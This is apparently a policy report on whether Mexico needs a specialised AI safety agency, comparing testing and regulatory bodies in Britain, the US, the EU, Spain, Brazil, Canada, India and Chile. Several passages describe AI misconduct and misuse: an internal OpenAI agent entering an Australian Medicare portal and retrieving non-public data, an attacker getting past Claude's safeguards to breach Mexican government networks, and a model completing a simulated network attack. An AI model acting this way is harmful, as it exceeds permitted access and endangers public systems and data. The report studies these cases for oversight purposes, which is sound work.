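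Britain's AI Security Institute studies the most serious risks of advanced AI and reports its findings to the government. It cannot order a company to do anything, and Britain has no general AI law for it to enforce. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the budget of the institute's American counterpart at 10 million dollars a year, about one-eighth of the British budget, which implies roughly 80 million dollars for Britain. The institute has more than 100 technical staff, some of whom held senior posts at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It attributes this to an unusual structure that lets it operate "like a startup" inside the civil service.

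In its annual report for 2025–26, DSIT (2026) calls the institute the world's leading government capability for AI safety and security research. DSIT is the institute's parent ministry and has reason to praise it, but the institute's record is solid. By March 2026 the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, signed access agreements with the major frontier developers and published a report on trends in frontier AI. It also offers Inspect, its software for running model evaluations, for free, so a new institute in another country could use it from the first day instead of building its own.

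### How a voluntary test works

Developers let the institute test their models under agreements that they sign by choice. The full terms are mostly confidential, but a test usually goes like this:

1. The developer gives the testers access, normally through the kind of connection its business customers use. It may also supply a version with some safeguards switched off, which shows what the model could do if somebody got round them.
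2. The testers set the model tasks in areas such as biology, chemistry and computer security.
3. They send the results to the developer in private.
4. The developer decides whether to fix a fault, delay the release or go ahead.
5. The institute publishes a summary and holds back details that would help an attacker.

For example, in April 2026 the institute published its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, had announced the model that month and restricted it to selected organisations because it was so good at finding security flaws. The testers first gave it hacking puzzles, and it solved 73 per cent of the expert-level ones. They then had it attack a simulated company network. A full attack took 32 steps, which they estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole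 attack, which it did in three of its ten attempts, and it got through 22 steps on average.

The testers acknowledged that this result does not show whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-protected company, because the simulated network had no defenders watching it and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The score also depended on how many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) the model could use. Its performance was still improving as it approached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. In July the institute warned more generally that a low-budget test can make a model look safer than it is and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

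The evaluation had no automatic consequences. Anthropic had already decided to restrict Mythos Preview, and the institute could not have forced it to. If Anthropic had put the model on general sale instead, the institute could only have warned ministers and the public.

Voluntary tests can lead to quick repairs. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that American government testers had found a way to take over ChatGPT Agent, and that it fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

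### The US centre

The American body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the standards institute NIST in the Department of Commerce. No statute established it. In June 2026 the science committee of the House of Representatives advanced a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte to put the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

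The US center's mandate is friendlier to industry than that of its British counterpart. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center as the industry's "primary point of contact" within the government. The center negotiates voluntary agreements with developers, helps write voluntary standards and leads unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that could threaten national security. Its mandate does not include the power to inspect or fine developers.

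Despite its small budget, the centre has had access to the most important models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had submitted models for security testing by June, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the latest agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which cover evaluations before release. ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* reports that these built on earlier partnerships, which the centre renegotiated to match Commerce Department directives. Because the agreements are voluntary, they can change whenever either side wants new terms.

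President Donald Trump added a second voluntary scheme on 2 June in *Executive Order 14409* (2026). According to the law firm Pillsbury, the director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are advanced enough to count as "covered". A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. A draft in May had allowed 90 days. Tech Policy Press reported that some officials had compared the plan to the US agency that licenses medicines, but that the order expressly rules out any compulsory licence or clearance.

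The scheme may not be voluntary in practice. Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that in late July it was still unclear how the review would work or what would count as a frontier model. The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework, but it did not release the document or the testing metrics, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. A legal analysis on Mondaq suggests that taking part may be close to compulsory, because a company that refuses risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) go further in *The strongest AI bills yet*, treating approval before release as effectively the administration's current approach.

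This arrangement puts companies under the pressure of a licensing requirement, but gives them no published test to prepare for and no decision to appeal. It also depends on leverage that few governments have, since the biggest developers are American and want contracts and goodwill from Washington.

Members of Congress want to replace it with law. Hashim and colleagues compare three bills, all of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

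- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, with independent organisations doing the checks.
- The FRONTIER Act also relies on independent organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they would test models even before staff could use them.

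The third proposal would make a testing centre much closer to a regulator, with a say over how fast developers increase their models' abilities. But most of its measures would start only after 18 months, and just one Republican has backed it.

### The EU AI Office

The European Commission created the AI Office by decision in January 2024, within its digital department. The AI Act then gave the Commission sole responsibility for supervising general-purpose models across the EU, and the Office does that work. It has more than 125 staff, including lawyers, technical specialists and economists. The Commission funds it from its own administrative budget and a digital funding programme, so there is no single annual figure to compare with the British one.

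Duties for providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Every provider must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents to the Office. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, so the EU avoids the problem Mexico would have with a California company that has no office in Mexico.

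In July 2025, the Office helped produce a code of practice that explains how to meet these duties. Most large developers signed it, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show in some other way that it meets the duties.

For the first year the Commission could not punish anyone for breaking the rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to:

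- demand documents and information from a provider;
- evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to source code if necessary;
- require a provider to reduce a serious risk;
- restrict a model's sale, or order the provider to withdraw or recall it;
- fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced any fines under these rules, so nobody yet knows how it will enforce them against a company that resists.

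### What a legal power adds

Suppose a developer tests whether its new model can help with chemical weapons, dislikes the results and refuses the British institute's request to see them. The institute can ask again, complain to a minister or try to reproduce the tests on the public version of the model without the company's help.

The European Commission can send a company a formal request for information that states its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. If the company ignores the request or sends misleading answers, it commits an offence whether or not the model is dangerous. For a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros, the maximum fine would be 600 million euros. The Commission must hear the company's defence before imposing a fine, and the company can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

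A company therefore has far more to lose by refusing a request from the EU than one from Britain. But the power to demand documents is useful only if officials can judge whether the tests in them were any good. The EU's AI Office has had to buy some of this expertise, and in 2025 it invited bids for about 9 million euros of outside help with evaluating risks such as biological weapons and cyber-attacks. Britain recruited testers first and never gave them the legal powers. Because the EU started with the powers, it has taken longer to publish any testing.

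Privacy software may make consent easier to obtain. NIST is working with OpenMined, which develops such software, on evaluations that let the model developer and the owner of the test data each protect their own information. This could remove one legitimate reason to refuse when a government holds sensitive test questions and a company wants to protect its model.

### Spain's AESIA

Spain was the first EU country to create an agency specifically to supervise AI. Parliament authorised the Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia Artificial (AESIA), a royal decree approved its statute in August 2023, and it began work in A Coruña in 2024. It is a state agency with its own legal personality, the nearest equivalent to a Mexican decentralised body. Spain set aside 5 million euros to launch it and planned for a staff of about 80.

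Spain's AI agency, AESIA, supervises how companies and public bodies use AI, while the European Commission oversees general-purpose models. Under the AI Act, AESIA can inspect high-risk systems and obtain their documentation. Penalties also require a Spanish law. The government approved a first draft of that law in March 2025, with fines for prohibited uses of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of turnover, the maximum in the AI Act.

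The draft would divide supervision between AESIA and existing regulators. The data protection agency would supervise biometric systems and border control, the central bank would keep credit scoring, and the electoral board would oversee systems that affect elections. AESIA would take most of the rest. Mexico has a similar set of sector regulators, so this model is more realistic there than a single authority over every use of AI. Hospitals and banks would still answer to inspectors who know their business, and the AI agency could supervise products that fall under no existing regulator.

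So far AESIA is better known for guidance than for penalties. Spain ran a regulatory sandbox with 12 high-risk systems to find out what compliance would involve, and in December 2025 the agency published 16 practical guides based on it. The guides matter to small firms, which can't afford a consultant to interpret the AI Act. The Act's full duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but in May negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone most of them to December 2027. AESIA will have existed for more than three years before the main rules it was created to enforce apply.

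The weak point of Spain's AI supervisory agency is its independence, because its chair is also the senior official responsible for the government's digital and AI policy. The same person therefore promotes AI and presides over the body that supervises it. The Mexican proposals to put a regulator inside ATDT have a more serious version of this flaw.

### Brazil's planned system

Brazil's Senate approved bill 2338/2023 in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, where it has moved slowly. Like the Mexican Senate draft, the bill sorts AI systems by risk and bans some uses. It also includes a duty to report serious security incidents and specific rules for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, which published accounts of the Mexican text do not mention.

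Brazil's AI bill would create a national system for AI regulation and governance, coordinated by the data protection authority, the ANPD. Existing regulators would continue to oversee their own sectors, while the ANPD would set general rules and cover activities that have no regulator. Fines would reach 50 million reais per infraction, or 2 per cent of a company's revenue in Brazil.

Brazil's constitution allows only the president to propose laws that give new duties to federal bodies, but a senator introduced the AI bill. A court could have struck down the whole supervisory system for that reason, so in December 2025 the government sent Congress a separate bill to create that system.

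Unlike a new agency, the ANPD already has staff, procedures and some experience of AI cases. In July 2024, without needing an AI law, it ordered Meta to stop training its models on Brazilians' posts or be fined 50,000 reais a day. Meta suspended the practice, and the ANPD let it resume at the end of August after it promised clearer notices and an easier way to object. In September 2025, the government turned the ANPD into a full regulatory agency and created 200 specialist posts, mainly so that it could enforce a new law on protecting children online.

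A data protection authority can reasonably handle complaints about profiling, credit scores and training data, but it is poorly suited to testing whether a model can design a pathogen. Nothing in the ANPD's history suggests that it could run such tests without hiring a different kind of specialist. Mexico's equivalent is now a ministry, so it would also start from a weaker position.

### Canada, India and Chile

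**Canada**, Mexico's partner in the USMCA, opened a safety institute within its industry ministry in November 2024. The institute has 50 million Canadian dollars over five years and shares the research work with the national research council and CIFAR, a scientific institute. It has no binding powers. The government also planned a law on high-impact AI systems, but the bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Canada supplements its small budget by joining foreign projects, including a British-led fund of more than 15 million pounds for research on keeping AI systems under human control.

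**India** announced its institute in January 2025. Universities and other research bodies do the work, each on its own subject, under the government's IndiaAI programme, and there is no central laboratory on the scale of Britain's. Projects have included detecting deepfakes and reducing bias, which have more to do with harms Indians already complain about than with pathogens. Dividing the work this way suits a country with many good engineers and little money for a new public body, and Mexico's public research centres could do the same.

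India's AI safety institute cannot order a company to do anything, and the national guidelines of November 2025 recommend relying on existing laws. India had tried a stricter approach in March 2024, when its technology ministry told large platforms to get permission before offering untested models to the public, though it had no office to process the applications. Start-ups and investors protested, and the ministry dropped the requirement within two weeks.

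**Chile**'s Chamber of Deputies approved a risk-based AI bill in October 2025 and sent it to the Senate. The new Personal Data Protection Agency would enforce it. The 2024 law that created the agency set 1 December 2026 as the date its main provisions take effect, so the agency would be learning to enforce data protection and AI rules at the same time. Chile has no institute to test advanced models.

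### Weaknesses

What British and American testers learn depends on what companies agree to show them, and the United States has been extending this voluntary approach. In September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a four-point pact with the White House that relies on internal controls and independent audits, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. ABC News reported that the government has not explained how it will check that the companies keep their promises.

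An outside auditor is better than none, but the company being audited chooses the auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that claims about AI safety still rest entirely on tests by developers or by vendors they select. "Entirely" is too strong, because government institutes also test models, and they charge developers nothing and don't need their business. But the criticism is fair for most models, since even the British institute has tested only a few dozen.

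Both institutes have also changed with their governments. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the minister responsible for DSIT, changed "Safety" to "Security" in the British institute's name. In his letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Most of the staff stayed and much of the work continued. The institute's remit no longer included bias and free speech, which matters to any country where the first complaints about AI are likely to be about unfair treatment.

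The American body has had three names in three years. It opened as the AI Safety Institute under President Joe Biden and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that the order made this the preferred term in official documents. The centre took its current name within a month. This latest change is harmless, but dropping "safety" from the name in 2025 was a real signal about priorities, and one that developers could understand.

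Its leadership has been even less stable. ABC News reports that the centre hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST has done both jobs. The centre also stopped publishing reports on how safely particular systems performed, and members of Congress began asking why in August. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear officials could soften or withhold inconvenient findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

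Both could turn out to be right, but the silence is the more serious problem. A testing body without legal powers influences companies mainly through what it tells the public and other governments. If it publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether it is careful or idle. Some work is still published through partners. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark to help government agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry, through a partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Other testers can use the benchmark, but it does not replace published results on named models.

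It is hard to show that any of these bodies has made AI safer overall. The repairs to ChatGPT Agent are good evidence that testers can help remove particular faults, but we don't know how many faults they missed, or whether OpenAI would have found the same ones a week later. Krywko also reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are developing faster than the methods for evaluating them. The regulators have even less to show, because those in Europe have had their strongest powers for only four months, and the powers planned in Brazil and Chile do not exist yet.

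Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led a review of 24 countries, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing. It found that most of the countries were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical evaluation, compliance checks and accountability. Fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The review used only public information up to the end of August 2026, so it may have missed confidential arrangements, and it measured preparations rather than results. Even so, it suggests that founding an agency is easier than developing these capabilities.

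### The bodies compared

The table uses much the same measures as the earlier one on the Mexican proposals. Budgets are yearly unless it states otherwise.

| Body | Legal basis and independence | Mandate | Binding powers | Money and staff | Access to models | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Unit of a ministry, with no founding statute | Test advanced models and study severe risks | None | About 80 million dollars; over 100 technical staff | Voluntary agreements, often before release | Over 30 models tested; free testing software |
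| US centre (CAISSI) | Part of NIST, with no founding statute; acting head | Test for national security risks; voluntary standards | None | 10 million dollars; described as tiny | Voluntary agreements with the main developers | Tests for at least five developers; stopped publishing its reports |
| EU AI Office | Commission decision and the AI Act; part of the Commission | Supervise general-purpose models | Information demands, evaluations, recalls and fines | No separate budget figure; over 125 staff | Legal right since August 2026 | Code of practice; no fines announced |
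| Spain's AESIA | State agency created by decree; a senior government official chairs it | Supervise uses of AI | Inspection under the AI Act; fines depend on a national law | 5 million euros to launch; about 80 staff planned | Documents and systems it supervises | Sandbox with 12 systems; 16 guides |
| Brazil's ANPD | Regulatory agency; its AI role is still a bill | Protect data; would coordinate AI regulators | Data protection orders and fines now; AI fines if the bill passes | 200 new posts from 2025 | Through data protection cases | Stopped Meta's training on Brazilians' posts for two months |
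| Canada's AI Safety Institute | Part of the industry ministry | Research on AI risks | None | 10 million Canadian dollars | Voluntary | Joint research with other countries |
| India's AI Safety Institute | Network under a government programme | Research on safe and fair AI | None | Paid from the IndiaAI programme | Voluntary | Research projects, including deepfake detection |
| Chile's data protection agency | Created by a 2024 law; its AI role is still a bill | Protect data; would enforce the AI law | Data protection fines; AI fines if the bill passes | New body | None specific to AI yet | Too new to have one |

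## Does Mexico need a specialised AI safety agency?

Mexico has a good case for a small public team that can test AI models and receive reports of serious incidents. The case for a large new agency is weaker, partly because much of the damage to Mexican public systems so far involved old software and misused passwords, which AI specialists cannot fix. The argument for an agency has four premises:

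1. Mexicans depend on models that foreign companies build.
2. Existing authorities lack staff who can judge those models.
3. Serious AI incidents cross borders.
4. A government without a technically competent contact may learn of them late.

If all four claims are true, somebody in Mexico should be doing this work, but they do not show that the work needs its own agency.

### Foreign models and Mexican staff

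Mexico develops some AI, including a language model that Saptiva built with the federal government, but most popular assistants come from abroad. Frida Ruh, co-founder of Wavy Node, wants a national strategy that adapts AI to Mexican needs and reduces dependence on Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Mexico Business News' *Experts Push AI Regulation in Mexico to Safeguard National Data* (2025).

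Importing AI models is not enough to justify a testing body. Mexico also imports its airliners and relies heavily on the safety work of the American and European authorities that certify them. But a chatbot, unlike an airliner, can behave differently depending on the user's language and circumstances. Ricardo Lira de la Vega, who represents Anthropic's Claude in Mexico, told a Senate event in October that rules from countries such as the United States and Japan would not necessarily suit Mexico, Hoy Tamaulipas reported. Foreign safety tests would not necessarily suit it either. British testers have little reason to check whether a model's safeguards work when users write in Mexican slang, or whether it gives voters in Chiapas the right instructions.

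The premise about staff is overstated. ATDT's AI Factory has at least 20 specialists, and SECIHTI can call on scientists in the public research centres. But ATDT's engineers build systems for the government, and no Mexican authority is known to have published a test of an advanced model's dangerous abilities. Mexico has people who could learn to do this testing, but nobody has assigned it to them.

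### The intrusions into Mexican public systems

In February 2026, the Israeli start-up Gambit Security reported that an unknown attacker had used Claude, with some help from ChatGPT, to break into Mexican government networks. The targets included the federal tax authority, the National Electoral Institute (INE), several state governments and Monterrey's water utility, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). Gambit said the attacker stole 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the taxpayer records must include companies and probably old or duplicate entries.

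Gambit delayed its full report until April to give the victims time to respond. In the report, Gambit counted nine breached organisations and said the campaign ran from late December to mid-February, according to VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*.

Some of the alleged victims dispute this account. INE said it had found no unauthorised access, and Jalisco's government denied that anyone had breached its systems. Gambit also had a commercial reason to seek attention, since it announced 61 million dollars in funding on the day it released its findings. But the account is hard to dismiss entirely, because Anthropic investigated the claims, banned the accounts involved and acknowledged that the attacker had eventually got past Claude's safeguards. OpenAI also banned accounts but said its tools had refused the requests that broke its rules, while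 Gambit said ChatGPT had helped.

OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026) lists the case as an incident that caused real harm, despite the official denials. An AI system generated that classification, so it is not independent confirmation.

*Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government* (Valverde, 2026) reports that the Ministry of Anti-Corruption opened several investigations to find out whether outsiders had broken in or staff had misused their credentials. A team that understood the models could have helped by asking both companies for their records, checking whether newer versions of Claude still had the same weakness, and warning other public bodies what to look for. It could also have published an account independent of the companies and the institutions with something to lose. But it would not have repaired the 20 or more security flaws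 that Gambit says the attacker exploited.

### The Medicare breach in Australia

The OpenAI case in Australia is the best test of whether a competent contact helps a government learn of incidents sooner. An internal OpenAI model without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending when it got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents tabled in parliament:

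- **19 June:** The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data. Some accounts give 18 June, probably because of the time difference.
- **12 August:** By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for security tips from the public.
- **11 September:** Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
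- **15 September:** Services Australia confirms that the vulnerability exists.
- **About 19 September:** The prime minister's office, the national cyber security officials and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach.

*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public a few days later and criticised OpenAI's response. The direct harm seems to have been small. *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026) reports that Albanese said the government did not believe the agent had accessed any personal information.

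It is still partly unclear what the agent did. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog's summary of the press coverage, cites an analysis by the news site The Record, which found that the portal had allowed guest access since 2025. Some of the supposed hacking may therefore have been ordinary use of the site. However, OpenAI said in its email that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but later said publicly that the model had retrieved some. A government needs its own technical staff to notice such a discrepancy and ask about it.

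The premise about late warnings is only half right, because Australia already had an AI safety institute. OpenAI caused most of the delay by sending its email 83 days after the breach. Australian officials were then slow to tell each other, and the institute learned of the breach nine days after the email, no sooner than the prime minister's office did.

According to Bot Mutiny, Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not mention the incident when they met earlier in September. Sheinbaum's conversation with a visitor from OpenAI therefore does not guarantee that the company would warn Mexico promptly.

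Mexico would have been no better prepared. If an AI agent entered a Mexican social security portal, its developer would have no specific duty to tell the government and no designated AI office to contact. An agency could serve as that office, but a duty to report would require a law or at least a written agreement with the developer.

The incident extended beyond Australia. According to El Financiero's *OpenAI admite que sus modelos vulneraron la seguridad de sitios web* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that its models had also accessed public information on US government sites, including those of the Census Bureau and the securities regulator, and notified organisations that might have been affected. Bot Mutiny also reports that researchers found AI agents had tried to probe Canada's national archive, where officials saw no sign of a breach. The premise that incidents cross borders is the best supported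 of the four.

### AI in the 2024 and 2027 elections

Election deepfakes are the example Mexican politicians mention most readily. The Eon Institute, a Mexican think tank, found 44 cases in the 2024 elections of people using AI to discredit candidates' statements or change the narrative about politicians and parties. Daniela Rojas, the institute's deputy director of programmes, gave the figure in press coverage circulated by the Cámara de Diputados (2026).

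Forty-four cases is a small number for an election that filled more than 20,000 posts, although the institute could count only the cases it found. Sheinbaum also won the presidency by more than 30 percentage points, so a few fake videos could hardly have changed the result. Rojas co-wrote the institute's study, Del Pozo and Rojas Arroyo's *Generative AI and Its Influence on Mexico’s 2024 Elections*. The study found limited use of generative AI for electoral manipulation and drew attention to its role in financial fraud, according to the summary in the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *AI and it's influence in Mexico's 2024 elections*.

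The German foreign policy institute DGAP attributes the limited impact to one party's dominance, but warns in its paper *Mexico* that this should not hide the need for AI governance in later elections. A convincing fake would be more likely to affect the result of a closer race. Fakes can also harm people without changing the result. International IDEA's *Inteligencia artificial e integridad de la información* (2025), which examined the 2024 elections in Mexico and Brazil, found that degrading content made without consent disproportionately targeted women and LGBTQIA+ candidates.

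An agency would come too late for the June 2027 elections. The Constitution bars fundamental changes to election law once the electoral process begins, normally in the September before the vote. Sheinbaum said in January 2026 that her planned electoral reform would cover AI in campaigns and include fines, but even with good rules, INE would still have to judge within hours whether a suspicious recording is authentic. A small group of forensic specialists on loan from universities could help with that in 2027, whether or not Congress creates an agency.

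### Cost, duplication and scarce specialists

Cost is a poor objection to a small team, though a much better one to a national regulator with inspectors in every state. The US testing centre has a budget of 10 million dollars a year, a small fraction of the roughly 6 billion pesos planned for the Coatlicue supercomputer.

The worry about duplication is better founded. ATDT's *Política de Ciberseguridad APF*, the cybersecurity policy for the federal administration, already gives responsibilities to ATDT and its cybersecurity directorate. Banks, medicines and elections have their own authorities. Salazar (2026), in *Legislar sobre inteligencia artificial*, points out that regulating a language model differs from regulating facial recognition, a credit algorithm or a diagnostic tool. That is a good reason to leave a bank's credit model with the banking commission, which understands lending.

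Banks, hospitals and campaigns may all use the same general-purpose model. If the banking commission, Cofepris and INE each hired people to test it, they would pay for much of the same work three times. A shared laboratory would reduce duplication as long as it left decisions about banks, medicines and campaigns to the existing authorities.

The shortage of specialists is harder to answer, because anyone who joins an agency leaves a university, a company or another public body. The cybersecurity policy lists strengthening specialised talent as an objective. *Hacia una política de inteligencia artificial centrada en los derechos humanos* (Ricaurte, Cortés and colleagues, 2024) recommends creating AI research jobs in universities and the public sector, with suitable working conditions and infrastructure. That would increase the supply, but only over several years. Until then, Mexico would do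 better to share its specialists than to let a new agency compete for them.

### Leverage and political control

Mexico cannot easily force a foreign developer to cooperate. López Martínez argues that the quality of Mexico's institutions should match the country's importance in AI infrastructure. Mexico's server exports grew by 172.1 per cent in the year to June 2026, but 93.9 per cent of them went to the United States. Restricting those exports to put pressure on American AI companies would hurt Mexican factories first. Mexico Business News also warned that adopting stricter rules than Mexico's trading partners could cause tension in the renegotiation of the USMCA.

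A testing team needs less leverage than a regulator. Gambit had no legal powers, yet both Anthropic and OpenAI responded to its findings and banned accounts. Companies also want Mexican customers, including public bodies, which could use their contracts to require suppliers to report incidents. Access to unreleased models would be much harder to get, so Mexican testers would probably have to start with versions already on sale. They could still find faults, but not before the public could.

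Political capture could take two forms. A government might use the agency to label its critics' posts as dangerous AI content, or it might stop the agency from embarrassing public institutions. The Gambit case shows how the second could happen. ATDT did not comment on the breaches when reporters asked, and INE denied that any had happened. A testing team that reported to either body would have found it awkward to publish evidence that the attack was real.

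Congress could reduce the first danger by giving the agency no authority over political speech. The second is harder to prevent. Legal independence would help, but the abolition of several autonomous bodies in 2024 showed that even constitutional protection may not last. Universities could add some protection by keeping copies of test results and publishing their own, since a minister cannot dismiss their researchers.

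Companies could also gain too much influence. The Senate event where Lira spoke was called "MeetUp Claude", after Anthropic's product. Legislators should hear from developers, but an agency that tests Claude would need to keep more distance from Anthropic.

### Strategy and cybersecurity first?

Another objection is that Mexico needs a national strategy first. At the September debate at UNAM, specialists called for a national vision that would promote Mexico's own AI capabilities and applications, according to ABC Color's *México avanza hacia una ley de IA* (2026). Ricaurte and colleagues, including Salma Jalife, who spoke at that debate, call for a strategy that names the responsible institutions and sets budgets, indicators and ways to compensate people for harm. None of their 14 main recommendations is to create a new AI agency.

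Mexico needs someone to answer a developer's call about a breach whether it hopes to train its own frontier models or only to use foreign ones, so the lack of a strategy is a weak reason to leave that job undone. A strategy would still help to decide how large an agency should be and which systems it should test first.

The strongest argument against an agency is that cybersecurity should come first. Two other leaks did not require an advanced model. The first, in January 2026, exposed data from federal, state and party institutions. According to TV Azteca's *Ciberataque filtró datos de instituciones federales, estatales y partidistas en México*, ATDT acknowledged that the attackers had used valid usernames and passwords, and some of the systems were more than 20 years old. Valverde reported that the second, a September 2025 leak at the social security institute, affected nearly 20 million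 pensioners and that the institute blamed an insider.

Closing old accounts and replacing obsolete systems would protect people from both human and AI attackers. If the government had to choose between that work and an AI agency, it should choose the security work. But a small testing team would cost so little by comparison that the government would rarely have to choose. The team could show security staff what the newest models can do. It would also cover dangers that the security work does not address, such as a model that gives harmful medical advice or helps someone make a weapon.

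*Regulación de la IA en México* (2026), a guest column in El Financiero, argues that effective regulation should instead work with companies so that they build good AI governance into their own operations. Companies do know their own systems best, and no agency could supervise every use. But a company's internal governance can find a problem without promptly alerting the people who need to know. OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach almost a month before the company emailed Services Australia, which was responsible for the portal.

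### What Mexicans have said they want

The most direct evidence of support for an agency comes from a pilot survey in Yucatán of 36 students, professors and researchers. Researchers working with the Polytechnic University of Yucatán and CentroGeo, a public research centre, translated and adapted questions from a large international survey of AI researchers conducted in 2023, and added a section on local social and economic concerns. Respondents broadly agreed that the government should regulate AI and that Mexico should have a specialised AI safety agency.

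The survey is very weak evidence of national opinion. Most respondents came from one university, and all worked or studied in academic institutions. The sample of 36 people was not random, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. People from an AI safety course also proposed the project and helped choose the questions, which could have affected both the wording and who took part. An academic reviewer criticised the sample size and asked how the researchers had checked that the survey was reliable.

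The researchers were open about these limits, since they were testing questions for a national survey. That survey should ask people to choose between an agency and other uses of the money, because it is easy to support a new public body when nobody mentions the alternatives.

Politicians and experts agree more on the need to regulate AI than on whether Mexico needs a safety agency. Participants in México IA+, a conference of specialists, officials and business people, said that AI was advancing faster than the law could regulate it, according to El Imparcial's *México enfrenta el reto de regular la inteligencia artificial* (2026). Ricardo Monreal, the leader of the Morena deputies, said in a video made with AI in February that the time had come to legislate, but neither statement amounts to support for a safety agency.

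| Person or group | Position | What it implies for an agency |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Rolando Zapata Bello (PRI) | Legislators should understand AI before setting rules, then keep the rules up to date | His committee's draft proposes a broad authority |
| Senator Juanita Guerra Mena (Green Party) | Congress should hear specialists before defining companies' duties | Her own bill would create a body that authorises products before sale |
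| Ricardo Lira de la Vega (Anthropic) | Mexico needs rules suited to its own conditions | No reported position |
| Pedro Salazar (UNAM) | AI should be auditable and explainable, with clear accountability | Supports oversight, but different uses need different rules |
| José Ramón López-Portillo | An independent body should have resources, clear powers and academic backing | Supports a regulator, which could include testing |
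| Eon Institute | Mexico should prepare for AI in future elections | Supports stronger governance, with no particular body |

López-Portillo comes closest to endorsing an agency, but he makes academic backing a condition. This condition matters because universities have much of the expertise the agency would need. In October, Guerra Mena took a more cautious position than she had in the bill she presented ten months earlier.

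### Alternatives to a new agency

Mexico could get some of the benefits of a specialised agency without creating one. The options differ most in whether they could handle confidential information about an incident and criticise the government's own systems.

| Option | Main advantage | Main weakness | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit within ATDT | It could start quickly, with existing powers over federal software | It would have to judge its parent's systems | Well placed to receive and pass on urgent reports |
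| University consortium | It would bring together scarce specialists and have more freedom to criticise | Grants may end, and universities cannot give orders to ministries | Would need confidentiality agreements and a government partner |
| Regional institute | Countries could share costs and tests in Spanish and Portuguese | Governments would have to agree on funding, leadership and secrecy | Too slow as the first contact |
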